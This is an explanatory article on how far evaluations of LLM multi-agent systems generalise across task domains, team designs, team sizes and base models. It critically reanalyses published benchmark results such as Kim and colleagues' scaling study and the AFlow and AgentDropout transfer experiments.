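# How far evaluations of LLM multi-agent systems generalise beyond the domains, pipelines, team sizes and models tested

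## What a multi-agent evaluation measures and what it holds fixed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an LLM multi-agent system, two or more language-model agents work on one task and combine their outputs. Since 2023 researchers have built such systems to write code, answer exam questions, browse the web and analyse company filings, and have run many experiments comparing a team with a single agent. A typical experiment covers a handful of tasks, a few team designs and often one language model, but the conclusions tend to be about multi-agent systems in general. Testing whether those conclusions hold for other tasks, teams and models requires separate evidence.

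### Agents, pipelines and base models

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a role, instructions and usually some tools. On each pass, the model reads the history and chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code. The result goes into the history and the loop starts again. In *TopoDIM* (2026), a paper on the automatic design of agent teams, an agent consists of a base model, a role such as "math solver", a context of knowledge and past dialogue, and a set of external tools.

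The base model is the language model that an agent runs on. Agents in a team often share one, in which case the "programmer" and the "code reviewer" are the same network given different instructions. To pass a message, the software usually pastes one agent's reply into the next agent's prompt.

A pipeline is the full fixed arrangement of a system: the roles, the prompts, the order of the calls, the links between agents and the rule that produces the final answer. Topology means only which agents can send messages to which others. The number of agents, n, is a separate choice. Some papers also include the agents' roles in "topology", which makes it hard to tell whether the links or the roles have changed.

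### Five architectures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define five architectures that cover the common ways of coordinating agents.

| Architecture | Who can message whom | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; there is one loop and one memory | The agent answers |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator and never sees the others' work | The aggregator joins the outputs together |
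| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker; workers have no contact with one another | The orchestrator divides the task, reads the findings over several rounds and combines them |
| Decentralised | Every agent can message every other | The agents debate for several rounds and settle on a consensus |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised design, plus some direct links between workers | The orchestrator decides, after workers have also compared notes |

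A single agent that checks and revises its own work still counts as one agent, because everything happens in one loop.

The architectures differ considerably in how many model calls they make. Suppose each agent may take ten steps, each team has three workers, and teams whose agents communicate do so over two rounds. The single agent then makes about 10 model calls. The independent team makes 30, plus one to combine the outputs, while the centralised and decentralised teams make a little over 60. Unless the experimenter cuts the steps per agent to compensate, the architectures being compared also differ in the amount of computation they use.

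The labels are less precise than the table suggests. In Kim and colleagues' independent design, the aggregator joins the workers' answers without voting or checking. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests an "ensemble" whose workers also answer separately, but a judge then picks the best answer. A reader could fairly call both designs "independent", but a result about one need not hold for the other.

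### A score is one point in a large space

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score of an agent team on a benchmark depends on at least five things, so one can write it as a function

S(d, t, n, m, b)

where d is the domain of the tasks, t the topology, n the agent count, m the base model and b the compute budget, counted in model calls or in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The list could be longer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that scores also move with the harness (the software that runs the agent), the environment and the evaluator. Most studies fix these and say little about them.

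Each tested configuration gives the value of S at one point. Even a coarse grid of ten domains, four team topologies, five team sizes, ten base models and three budgets has 6,000 points, and no study tests close to that many.

*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a fair example of what studies cover. The researchers train a small generator that picks groups of expert roles for a given task and links the groups together. They compare this method with 13 others on six benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), HumanEval (short Python functions), and four sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, MultiArith, SVAMP and AQuA). Nearly all the experiments use the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with at most three rounds of interaction. GoAgent averages 93.84%, against 80.80% for a single plain call to the model.

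That is 84 scores, but m hardly varies across them, the cap on rounds is the same throughout, and four of the six domains are school mathematics. The six benchmarks are also static, meaning that a model can answer each question in one reply without taking actions and observing the results. It is harder to say how t and n vary. Each GoAgent group has its own roles and internal links, so a new topology usually brings new roles with it. Chen and colleagues also write the group prompts so that a single model call can simulate a whole group, which makes the number of agents depend on what counts as an agent.

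The test sets are small as well. The MMLU sample has 153 questions, so GoAgent's lead over the next best method, 91.50% to 89.54%, amounts to three questions. Each score has a standard error of more than two points at that sample size. Weak statistics are common in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

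*TopoDIM* covers models better, with three base models in its main comparison, but it again uses six static benchmarks, three of them the same as GoAgent's, and starts every run from five agents. The wider literature also concentrates on a few benchmarks and models. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of 114 academic and industry sources, 52 sources used benchmarks. Of these, 29 used HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and six used SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software projects. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made up about half of the model uses the reviewers counted.

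### Three kinds of validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. It is easy to confuse with two other properties, and a study can fail on either of them even in its original setting.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Constructs such as "reasoning" and "collaboration" cannot be measured directly, as height can, so researchers look for agreement among tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of one ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else. Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can fail to measure the intended ability. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on it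 would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Similarly, HumanEval tests whether a system can write a short function to a complete specification. It gives no direct evidence about whether the system can navigate a large codebase or recover from another agent's mistake, which are the abilities people usually have in mind when they want a team of agents.

Internal validity concerns whether the comparison was fair. If a team beats a single agent while using five times as many tokens, the extra tokens may explain the better result. To test this on questions that require several linked facts, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five team designs the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 0.390 across models and datasets, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 0.380. With only 100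 tokens, the debate averaged 0.370 and the single agent 0.290, but Tran and Kiela regard that budget as too small for any useful reasoning.

Even this control is slightly imperfect. On one dataset, two of the team designs still outscored the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 500 tokens, by 0.660 to 0.600. Tran and Kiela also found that a single Gemini call tends to show much less reasoning than its budget allows, while a team, which makes several calls, shows more. The single agent and the teams may therefore have used different numbers of tokens under the same budget.

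Zhu and colleagues propose that an evaluator should declare what the candidate is, which components belong to it, and whether everything else stays fixed or varies on purpose. Any other difference between candidates is a confound. Testing the same candidate under a declared set of changed conditions then measures its robustness, or external validity. By this standard, GoAgent's average across six domains describes a method for generating pipelines rather than a single pipeline, because Chen and colleagues train the generator on 40 or 60 questions from each dataset.

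The order of these checks matters. A gain that came from extra compute will disappear once the budgets are equal. If someone equalises them in a new domain, the result will appear not to have transferred, when teamwork had produced no gain in the first place.

### Four kinds of claim

People who ask whether a result generalises often have different kinds of result in mind. A study can report an absolute score, a gain over the single-agent baseline, a ranking of pipelines or an explanation of why one pipeline does best. Any of these can still hold when conditions change, even if the others do not.

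Absolute scores are the most fragile, since a harder test lowers every system's score. A gain over a baseline seems less fragile, but it depends on two scores, and either can change. G-Designer, an earlier method for designing topologies, appears in both of the papers described above. On HumanEval, it gains 16.94 points over the plain single agent in the GoAgent comparison, but only 3.24 to 4.08 points in *TopoDIM*, depending on the base model. Its final scores are closer, at 88.33% in the GoAgent comparison and 85.47% to 93.54% in *TopoDIM*. The plain single agent's scores differ more, at 71.39% in the GoAgent comparison and at least 82.23% in *TopoDIM*.

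The choice of baseline also affects the result. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) re-tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four base models. On GPT-4o-mini, the methods beat a plain prompt in 34 of 45 cases. But no method beat chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a single model to think step by step, in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

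The ranking of two methods can reverse from one evaluation to another. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compared the original multi-agent debate method with chain-of-thought on HumanEval. Debate led by 84.70% to 74.67% in the paper that used GPT-4o, and trailed by 68.09% to 78.05% in the one that used GPT-4o-mini. The prompts and other implementation details may also have differed, so these results do not establish that the base model caused the reversal. Smaller reversals occur within a single paper. In the GoAgent results, a chain of agents beats a tree on GSM8K (88.30% to 85.20%) but loses to it on SVAMP (87.17% to 88.91%), although the SVAMP gap is small enough to be noise.

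Explanations are a different matter, because a good one says where the ranking should flip. Tran and Kiela have a candidate. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that agents in a team derive from C and pass on. Processing cannot add information about the answer, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers. When a context is long or noisy they use only a degraded version of it, and nothing guarantees that the degraded version beats a well-made set of messages. The account thus predicts that single agents win on clean, short contexts and that teams may catch up on messy ones. If it is right, it will outlive many changes in who wins.

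However, the inequality assumes that the messages contain only information already in C. Agents that fetch different documents break that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### When the effect of one factor depends on another

When gains and rankings fail to carry over, the cause is usually an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. An invented example shows the arithmetic.

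| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pipeline B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Advantage of A | +0.10 | −0.15 |

If both pipelines had scored 0.20 lower in the second domain, at 0.50 and 0.40, the absolute scores would not have transferred, but A's advantage and the ranking would have stayed the same. Difficulty alone would explain that change. In the table, however, A's advantage changes by 0.25 and reverses sign, which is the interaction between pipeline and domain.

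A study that pools the two domains in equal parts will find that B is better by 0.025, even though A is better in Domain 1 and B's lead in Domain 2 is much larger than that. The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions, so whoever assembles the benchmark suite determines which pipeline wins, probably without meaning to. The two pipelines tie if three-fifths of the questions come from Domain 1, and A wins if the share is any larger.

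Real results show the same thing in a milder form. How a better base model changes the value of teamwork depends on the benchmark. When *TopoDIM* switches from Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to the larger GPT-OSS-120B, its gain over a plain single agent rises from 2.92 to 5.70 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On GSM8K the gain falls from 4.49 to 2.44 points, partly because the stronger model already scores 95.90% alone and has little room to improve.

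Varying one factor at a time will not reveal an interaction between factors. If researchers test a pipeline in five domains on one base model, and then test it on that model and four others in one of those domains, they cover 9 of the 25 combinations, and an interaction would show up only in the other 16. Kim and colleagues crossed the factors, which requires more runs. They tested all five architectures on nearly every pairing of nine base models with six benchmarks.

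## How results change with the task domain

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim and colleagues crossed the factors, so they could compare the same team designs on very different kinds of work. One design raised the average score by four-fifths on one benchmark and halved it on another.

### Six benchmarks under one design

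All six benchmarks require an agent to act over several steps and respond to what it finds. The agent answers questions an entry-level analyst would handle in Finance-Agent, crafts items in the game Minecraft in PlanCraft, and does office tasks such as email and scheduling in Workbench. It looks for information spread over many web pages in BrowseComp-Plus, repairs real software in SWE-bench Verified, and works at a command line in Terminal-Bench.

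Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five architectures on the first four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. They report using eight models on the other two benchmarks, which added 80 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same across architectures. The changes below are relative to the single agent's mean score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team | Worst team |
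|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

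The centralised team gained 28.2 percentage points on Finance-Agent and lost 28.6 on PlanCraft. The gain looks larger than the loss when both are expressed as relative changes. All three model families gained on Finance-Agent and lost on PlanCraft.

The rows for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less reliable than the others, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, which leaves an error of about 20 points either way on a single score. For example, GPT-5 working alone on SWE-bench scored 65%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 85%. Averaging over models helps, but every model attempted the same 20 tasks, so the average still depends on the choice of tasks. The published table of scores for these two benchmarks also lists nine models instead of eight, and the reported percentages match nine. With nine models, the independent team's 2% gain on Terminal-Bench is 63 successes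 in 180 attempts, against 62 for the single agent.

The single agent and the teams were also only loosely matched on compute. Kim and colleagues say they equalised the maximum number of iterations, but their appendix allows a single agent ten and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 between them. In practice, the single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and the centralised team 27.7. Some of the gain on Finance-Agent may therefore come from doing more work. Extra work cannot explain the results on PlanCraft, where teams did worse despite a higher iteration limit.

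### Whether a task splits into parallel parts

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to decomposability, or how far a task can be split into parts that agents can do at the same time. They illustrate it with execution traces (logs of what the agents did).

To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, the single agent looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite, two by three), moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. This takes three turns, each depending on the one before. The centralised team splits the same job into three assignments. One worker researches the recipe, which a single lookup would provide, and another checks the inventory, which every agent can already see. Only the last worker crafts anything. The team uses much of its budget on messages, although the task needs hardly any.

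On a finance question about a merger, by contrast, the single agent searches the news, searches EDGAR (the US database of company filings) only shallowly, and then spends turns three to seven following leads one at a time. In the centralised team, one worker covers regulation and news, the others pursue different lines of research, and the orchestrator combines the findings.

This explanation is plausible, but a pair of traces cannot establish it. Kim and colleagues come closest to a measurement by giving each benchmark a domain-complexity score between 0 and 1. One of the score's three ingredients is how much worse teams did than the single agent, and they calibrated the final score against the observed performance of teams, so it is not independent evidence of why teams did well or badly.

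Even with that advantage, the score fits the results poorly. Kim and colleagues put a threshold at about 0.40, with teams gaining below it and losing above it. Finance-Agent, which had the largest gain, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, which had the largest loss, scores 0.419, so both are just above the threshold. Decentralised teams gained on BrowseComp-Plus, which has by far the highest score (0.839), while every team design lost on SWE-bench Verified, which scores 0.255. Kim and colleagues note how close Finance-Agent and PlanCraft are, and conclude that strict dependence between steps matters more than complexity as such. That may well be right, but dependence between steps is also an ingredient of the score, and their table gives only the combined figure.

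The single agent's score does not explain the differences either. Kim and colleagues find that it is the most robust predictor overall, and that teams seldom help once one agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. But single agents score between 31% and 35% on Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, while the centralised team changes performance by +80.8%, +0.2% and −19% respectively. The benchmarks differ in subject matter, number of tools, task length and scoring method, and six benchmarks are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

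### Do the same architectures win everywhere?

Despite these reversals, Kim and colleagues write that architectural rankings "remained stable across domains", and give a Kendall's tau of 0.89.

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings of the same items. A pair of items is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

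τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Five architectures make ten pairs. The reported means rank them as follows.

| Rank | Finance-Agent | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centralised, 0.631 | Single agent, 0.568 |
| 2 | Decentralised, 0.609 | Hybrid, 0.346 |
| 3 | Hybrid, 0.604 | Decentralised, 0.332 |
| 4 | Independent, about 0.55 | Centralised, 0.282 |
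| 5 | Single agent, 0.349 | Independent, 0.170 |

Only three of the ten pairs of architectures keep their order: the centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams each beat the independent team on both benchmarks. The other seven pairs swap, so τ = (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4. Without the single agent, three of the remaining six pairs keep their order and τ is 0. The rankings on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified are closer, with only one pair swapped (τ = 0.8), although the gaps between architectures on SWE-bench Verified are small enough to be noise.

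Kim and colleagues do not explain which rankings they compared to get 0.89. It cannot be a single comparison of five architectures without ties, because tau then moves in steps of 0.2. Nor can it be the average over all pairs of domains. Where Finance-Agent and PlanCraft disagree about two architectures, any other domain has to side with one of them against the other. Its tau with Finance-Agent and its tau with PlanCraft therefore add up to 0.6 at most. Even if the four other domains agreed perfectly among themselves, the average over the 15 pairs of domains could not exceed

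(−0.4 + 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.53

The 0.89 must describe something else, perhaps the agreement between models within a domain. An earlier version of the paper, with only four benchmarks, reported the same number. In the abstract of the journal version, Kim and colleagues make a narrower claim, offering their framework for "within-domain architecture selection". The reported means are compatible with that claim, but they do not support choosing an architecture based on Finance-Agent results and using it for something like PlanCraft.

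### Debate across subjects

In most research on debate, agents answer static questions, then revise their answers after reading each other's. In the re-test by Zhang and colleagues, debate rarely beat chain-of-thought prompting, whatever the subject. Across the five debate methods together, debate won 9% of the comparisons and lost 48% on general knowledge, won 12.5% and lost 47.5% on mathematics, and won 5% and lost 60% on programming. The rest were ties.

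The differences between methods were larger. In mathematics, ChatEval, which gives the debaters different roles, lost none of its eight comparisons. Multi-Persona, in which one agent argues for an answer and another argues against it before a judge, lost all eight. The original Multi-Persona paper compared the method with chain-of-thought on only one dataset, which the same paper introduced. In the re-test, Multi-Persona won none of its 36 comparisons.

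Debate probably contributed little to one of the few multi-agent wins in programming. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentVerse scored 85.57% on HumanEval, against 78.05% for chain-of-thought. But for programming tasks AgentVerse adds a stage that runs the code and evaluates the result, and chain-of-thought got no such feedback. Even with that stage, AgentVerse scored lower than chain-of-thought on MBPP, another set of short programming problems (58.88% against 62.26%).

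In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) viewed at least one kind of debate more favourably, and concluded that debate helps more with reasoning than with recalling facts. They tested three methods with nine base models on 13 datasets, seven of text and six with images, covering knowledge, mathematics, medicine, natural science and complex reasoning.

Whether their scores support this depends on the baseline. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from the standard debate method with three agents and two rounds, across the five models they tested on text. Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times, here five, and taking the most common answer.

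| Subject | Over a plain prompt | Over chain-of-thought | Over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH, GSM-Hard) | +3.4 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Medicine (MedMCQA, MedQA) | +1.8 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Natural science (GPQA) | −1.8 | +0.5 | −2.2 |

Debate's gain over a plain prompt is largest in mathematics, but its gain over chain-of-thought is larger in knowledge than in mathematics. Compared with self-consistency, debate gains almost nothing in mathematics, which suggests that it was helping there mainly by producing several attempts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate scores below self-consistency with all five models. The baseline also affects which domain gains more on the image datasets. Over a plain prompt, debate gains 4.9 points on reasoning and 1.6 on knowledge, while over chain-of-thought it gains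 4.7 on reasoning and 6.3 on knowledge. Li and colleagues sampled 500 questions per dataset, so a single score has a standard error of about two points and the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

The ranking of debate methods also changes between text and images. Li and colleagues tested DMAD, which gives each agent a different reasoning strategy. DMAD averages lower than the standard debate method for all five models tested on text, but higher for all five tested on images, by 0.2 to 3 points. The pipeline could explain part of this reversal, because DMAD uses different strategies for text and images. Most of the models also differ between the two groups, although GPT-4o-mini is in both and shows the same reversal.

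Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, isolated the effect of discussion by comparing each group's majority vote before and after debate. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and gave them 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five random seeds. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K.

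The smallest of these falls are well within the margin of error, and the groups share models, so the ten losses are not independent findings. But the loss on CommonsenseQA fits the re-test by Zhang and colleagues, in which all five debate methods trailed chain-of-thought on that dataset with GPT-4o-mini. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often abandoned a correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning. Agents may be especially prone to this error on questions of everyday knowledge, where they have less to check than in a peer's arithmetic. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and offers both "wearing out" and "falling apart".

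### Depth, width and the cost of a handoff

Another account of why domains differ starts from the size of a task. Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe tasks by their depth, meaning the length of the reasoning, and their width, meaning the range of capabilities involved. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, restate the model in a simple form. An agent gets a step of width w right with probability u^w, where u is a number below 1, so its chance of completing d steps is

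S_single = (u^w)^d

In the team, N agents attempt every step separately. If at least one has the correct answer, an aggregator picks it with probability r:

S_team = [r(1 − (1 − u^w)^N)]^d

Suppose u is 0.9, w is 2, N is 3 and r is 0.95. Over five steps, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 75%. Over ten steps, these rates fall to 12% and 56%, so the team's relative advantage roughly doubles. Tang and colleagues likewise found in experiments with debate that the benefit of a team grew with both depth and width, and more strongly with depth.

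This seems to contradict PlanCraft, where the steps form a strict sequence and every team lost, but the teams work differently. In the formula, every agent attempts every step, no information is lost between steps, and the team makes N calls for each one the single agent makes. In the PlanCraft trace, the workers divided up a three-step task and had to pass information to each other. The formula also depends heavily on the aggregator. If r falls to 0.75, the team's chance of getting a step right drops to 0.74, below the single agent's 0.81, and the team's disadvantage grows with depth.

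Anchan and Sen's model is consistent with both results. A single agent keeps its whole history in context, and each step becomes less reliable as the context grows. They call this loss of reliability the attention tax. A fresh agent starts with a short context but relies on a summary from the previous agent, and the information lost in that summary is the handoff tax. Dividing the work helps when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff tax it adds.

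They illustrate this with an agent checking a ledger, using numbers they chose as plausible. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context. A fresh agent has about a 1% chance of making an error on a transaction, while a single agent handling all of them has a 5% chance by the twenty-second. Each handoff between agents lowers the chance of success by about 2%. A system that uses a new agent for every transaction does better than the single agent from 22 transactions onward. If a longer context did not make errors more likely, that system would never do better.

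In this model, a team is not at a disadvantage just because a task is strictly sequential. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by splitting it into single steps and having agents vote on each one. Few tasks are more sequential, but the position of the discs is easy to write down in full, so little information should get lost between steps.

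Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real version of the ledger task. They measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its context grew, and how much each handoff reduced accuracy. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of agents, each handling five steps, would overtake the single agent at a depth of 10 steps and outperform it at 20, 50 and 100. The chain did outperform it at all three depths, with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. The prediction used no results from the chain itself, so it was independent of the outcome in a way that Kim and colleagues' complexity score is not. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one task and one LLM. The shallowest run had 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at 10 has not been tested.

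The account fits Kim and colleagues' two extremes reasonably well. A PlanCraft item can take as few as three steps, so the context stays short and a handoff cannot shorten it much. Finance questions involve long documents, so dividing the work keeps each worker's context smaller. The workers may also fetch different documents, in which case Tran and Kiela's theorem does not apply. But neither study measured the two taxes on these benchmarks, and Anchan and Sen treat their placement of published results as qualitative. A developer could measure both taxes in a new domain before building a team, using only single-agent runs and some trial handoffs.

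## What happens when an optimised pipeline is moved to a new domain

Kim and colleagues used the same team designs in every domain. Developers of adaptive multi-agent systems instead fit the team to one domain, using software that tries different roles, prompts and links between agents on training tasks and keeps the combination that scores best. This search costs money and needs tasks with known answers, so developers may want to reuse the finished pipeline on other kinds of task.

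*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether optimised pipelines transfer to new domains. It used two search methods: AFlow, which builds a pipeline from almost nothing, and AgentDropout, which starts with a densely connected team and prunes it.

### How the two searches work

In *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a pipeline is a short program made up of calls to a language model. The optimiser starts from a template with a single call and no prompt, then repeats four steps for up to 20 rounds.

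The first step picks an existing pipeline to improve. The draw favours high scorers but always includes the blank template, so the search can start afresh. With n candidates, the chance of picking candidate i, which has score s_i, is

P(i) = 0.2 × (1/n) + 0.8 × exp(0.4(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(0.4(s_j − s_max))

Next, a language model reads the chosen pipeline, the record of earlier changes to it and logs of its answers, and makes one change. It may rewrite a prompt or add a ready-made block, such as one that reviews and revises an answer. The software then runs the new pipeline five times on validation questions and records whether the change helped. In a search on the GSM8K word problems, one change made the pipeline rephrase each problem with too much attention to discounts. Accuracy fell, but the example shows how easily a dataset's content can end up in the prompts.

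Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDropout*, work in the other direction. They give every possible link between agents a weight of 0.5, which is the probability that the link appears in a trial. They sample M versions of the network (10 or 20), run them on training questions and adjust the weights along the gradient

∇E[μ(G)] ≈ (1/M) Σ_m μ(G_m) ∇log p(G_m)

where μ(G_m) is the score of the m-th network and p(G_m) the probability of sampling it. Links that appear in successful networks therefore gain weight. In each round of discussion, the agents with the weakest links drop out. The weights of the remaining links return to 0.5, and a second phase of training, which also rewards sparse networks, determines which links to cut.

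AgentDropout does not change the roles, which So and colleagues generated beforehand with AgentInit. In AgentInit, one model drafts roles, another criticises them, and a selector picks a team that is relevant to the task and varied.

Wang and colleagues tested "domain transferability", but only among four sets of mathematical problems. Networks trained on one set averaged between 72.46% and 73.24% across all four, compared with 73.40% when each set had its own network. The roles came from ready-made files, so the test mainly showed how well the links between agents transfer between similar domains. Wang and colleagues warn that a developer would still need to design new roles and prompts for unfamiliar domains.

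### Training on one dataset and testing on six

So and colleagues moved pipelines much further, between six datasets. CaseHOLD contains questions about which legal holding fits a case, COM² contains questions about who committed a crime, and MuSiQue contains multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. SciBench and TheoremQA contain science and mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains true/false questions that draw on everyday knowledge. They optimised pipelines with AgentDropout, using 60 training questions from each dataset, and with AFlow, using 100. They then tested each finished pipeline on all six datasets without adapting it further. They did this three times with each of two base models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

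The table shows AgentDropout's mean accuracy with GPT-oss-20B, in per cent. Bold marks the home score, where training and test questions come from the same dataset.

| Trained on | Legal | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
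| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Maths | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 |
| Commonsense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** |

The pipeline trained on true/false questions scored 72.5% in its own domain and under 1% on the legal, detective and science tests. The answer format caused this drop, according to So and colleagues. For example, one question lists several actions that might have prevented a crime, and the agent that writes the final answer replies "True". Scores also fell sharply with Qwen3, where the commonsense pipeline scored 63.0% in its own domain and between 0.1% and 15.6% in others.

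This is a failure to transfer, but a rather shallow one, because an answer in the wrong format scores zero however good the reasoning behind it. The score is therefore little evidence of whether the team could have solved the problem. New instructions for the last agent might recover much of the loss.

### How to compute transfer loss

The legal pipeline scored 63.5% on the legal test and averaged 55.78% on the other five, which So and colleagues give as an example of a decline outside the training domain. But the other five tests may be harder, since the pipelines trained for them average only 56.3% on them.

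To separate transfer from difficulty, one can compare pipelines on the same test. Let S(a, b) be the score of a pipeline trained on domain a and tested on domain b. The change due to transfer is then

Δ(a→b) = S(a, b) − S(b, b)

and a negative value is a transfer loss. For the legal pipeline, Δ is −3.7 points on the detective test, −1.0 on multi-hop, +2.9 on science, +1.7 on maths and −2.5 on commonsense. The average is −0.5. Of the apparent drop of 7.7 points, 7.2 come from the difficulty of the tests.

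The individual changes are also close in size to the noise. With 229 to 1,004 questions per test, a single score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Two runs of the legal pipeline on the detective test scored 42.7% and 48.3%.

The same calculation for every training domain gives the following averages over the five foreign tests, in percentage points, again with GPT-oss-20B.

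| Trained on | AgentDropout | AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Detective | −16.0 | −1.4 |
| Multi-hop | +1.0 | −5.2 |
| Science | −9.0 | −2.5 |
| Maths | −0.5 | −6.1 |
| Commonsense | −42.8 | −9.4 |
| All | −11.3 | −3.8 |

The five moves from commonsense and the two to commonsense from detective and science account for 86% of AgentDropout's average loss of 11.3 points. The other 23 moves lose about two points on average. Answer format may explain most of the large losses, because all seven moves are to or from commonsense, which is the true/false test. It may also explain why the maths pipeline is an exception and does well on commonsense, since TheoremQA includes some true/false questions.

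The search method affects which domains produce pipelines that transfer well. AgentDropout's multi-hop pipeline transferred better than its other pipelines, but AFlow's multi-hop pipeline lost 10.0 points on the legal test and 24.9 on the commonsense test.

A pipeline optimised on the test's own domain can also be a poor reference point. AFlow's science pipeline scored 33.0% on the science test, the lowest of the six pipelines, so moving any of the others to science counts as a gain. Repeated searches can produce pipelines of very different quality. With Qwen3, three AFlow searches on maths produced pipelines that scored 63.4%, 27.0% and 62.2% on the maths test, a spread larger than most of the transfer losses. The transfer tables do not include single-agent scores, which would have given a steadier reference.

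### Roles matter more than links

So and colleagues call failures of domain transfer "topological overfitting", where "topology" includes the roles as well as the links. To find out which fails to transfer, they kept one part of the AgentDropout pipeline from the home domain and replaced the other with its counterpart from a foreign domain. The last two columns below show the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first column of figures shows the average change for the five complete foreign pipelines in the grid above.

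| Test | Foreign pipeline | Foreign roles only | Foreign links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | −15.3 | −15.2 | −0.6 |
| Detective | −12.9 | −13.4 | +2.8 |
| Multi-hop | −5.4 | −10.0 | −5.4 |
| Science | −8.0 | −8.6 | −0.2 |
| Maths | −11.0 | −12.2 | −2.5 |
| Commonsense | −15.3 | −18.6 | −1.5 |

Foreign roles, meaning those taken from a pipeline optimised for another domain, lower scores by 8.6 to 18.6 points. The effect of foreign links ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 2.8, with an average loss of 1.2. On every test except multi-hop questions, foreign roles alone lower scores about as much as a complete foreign pipeline, or somewhat more. Foreign links also lower scores most on multi-hop questions, which makes sense if agents have to combine facts from different documents.

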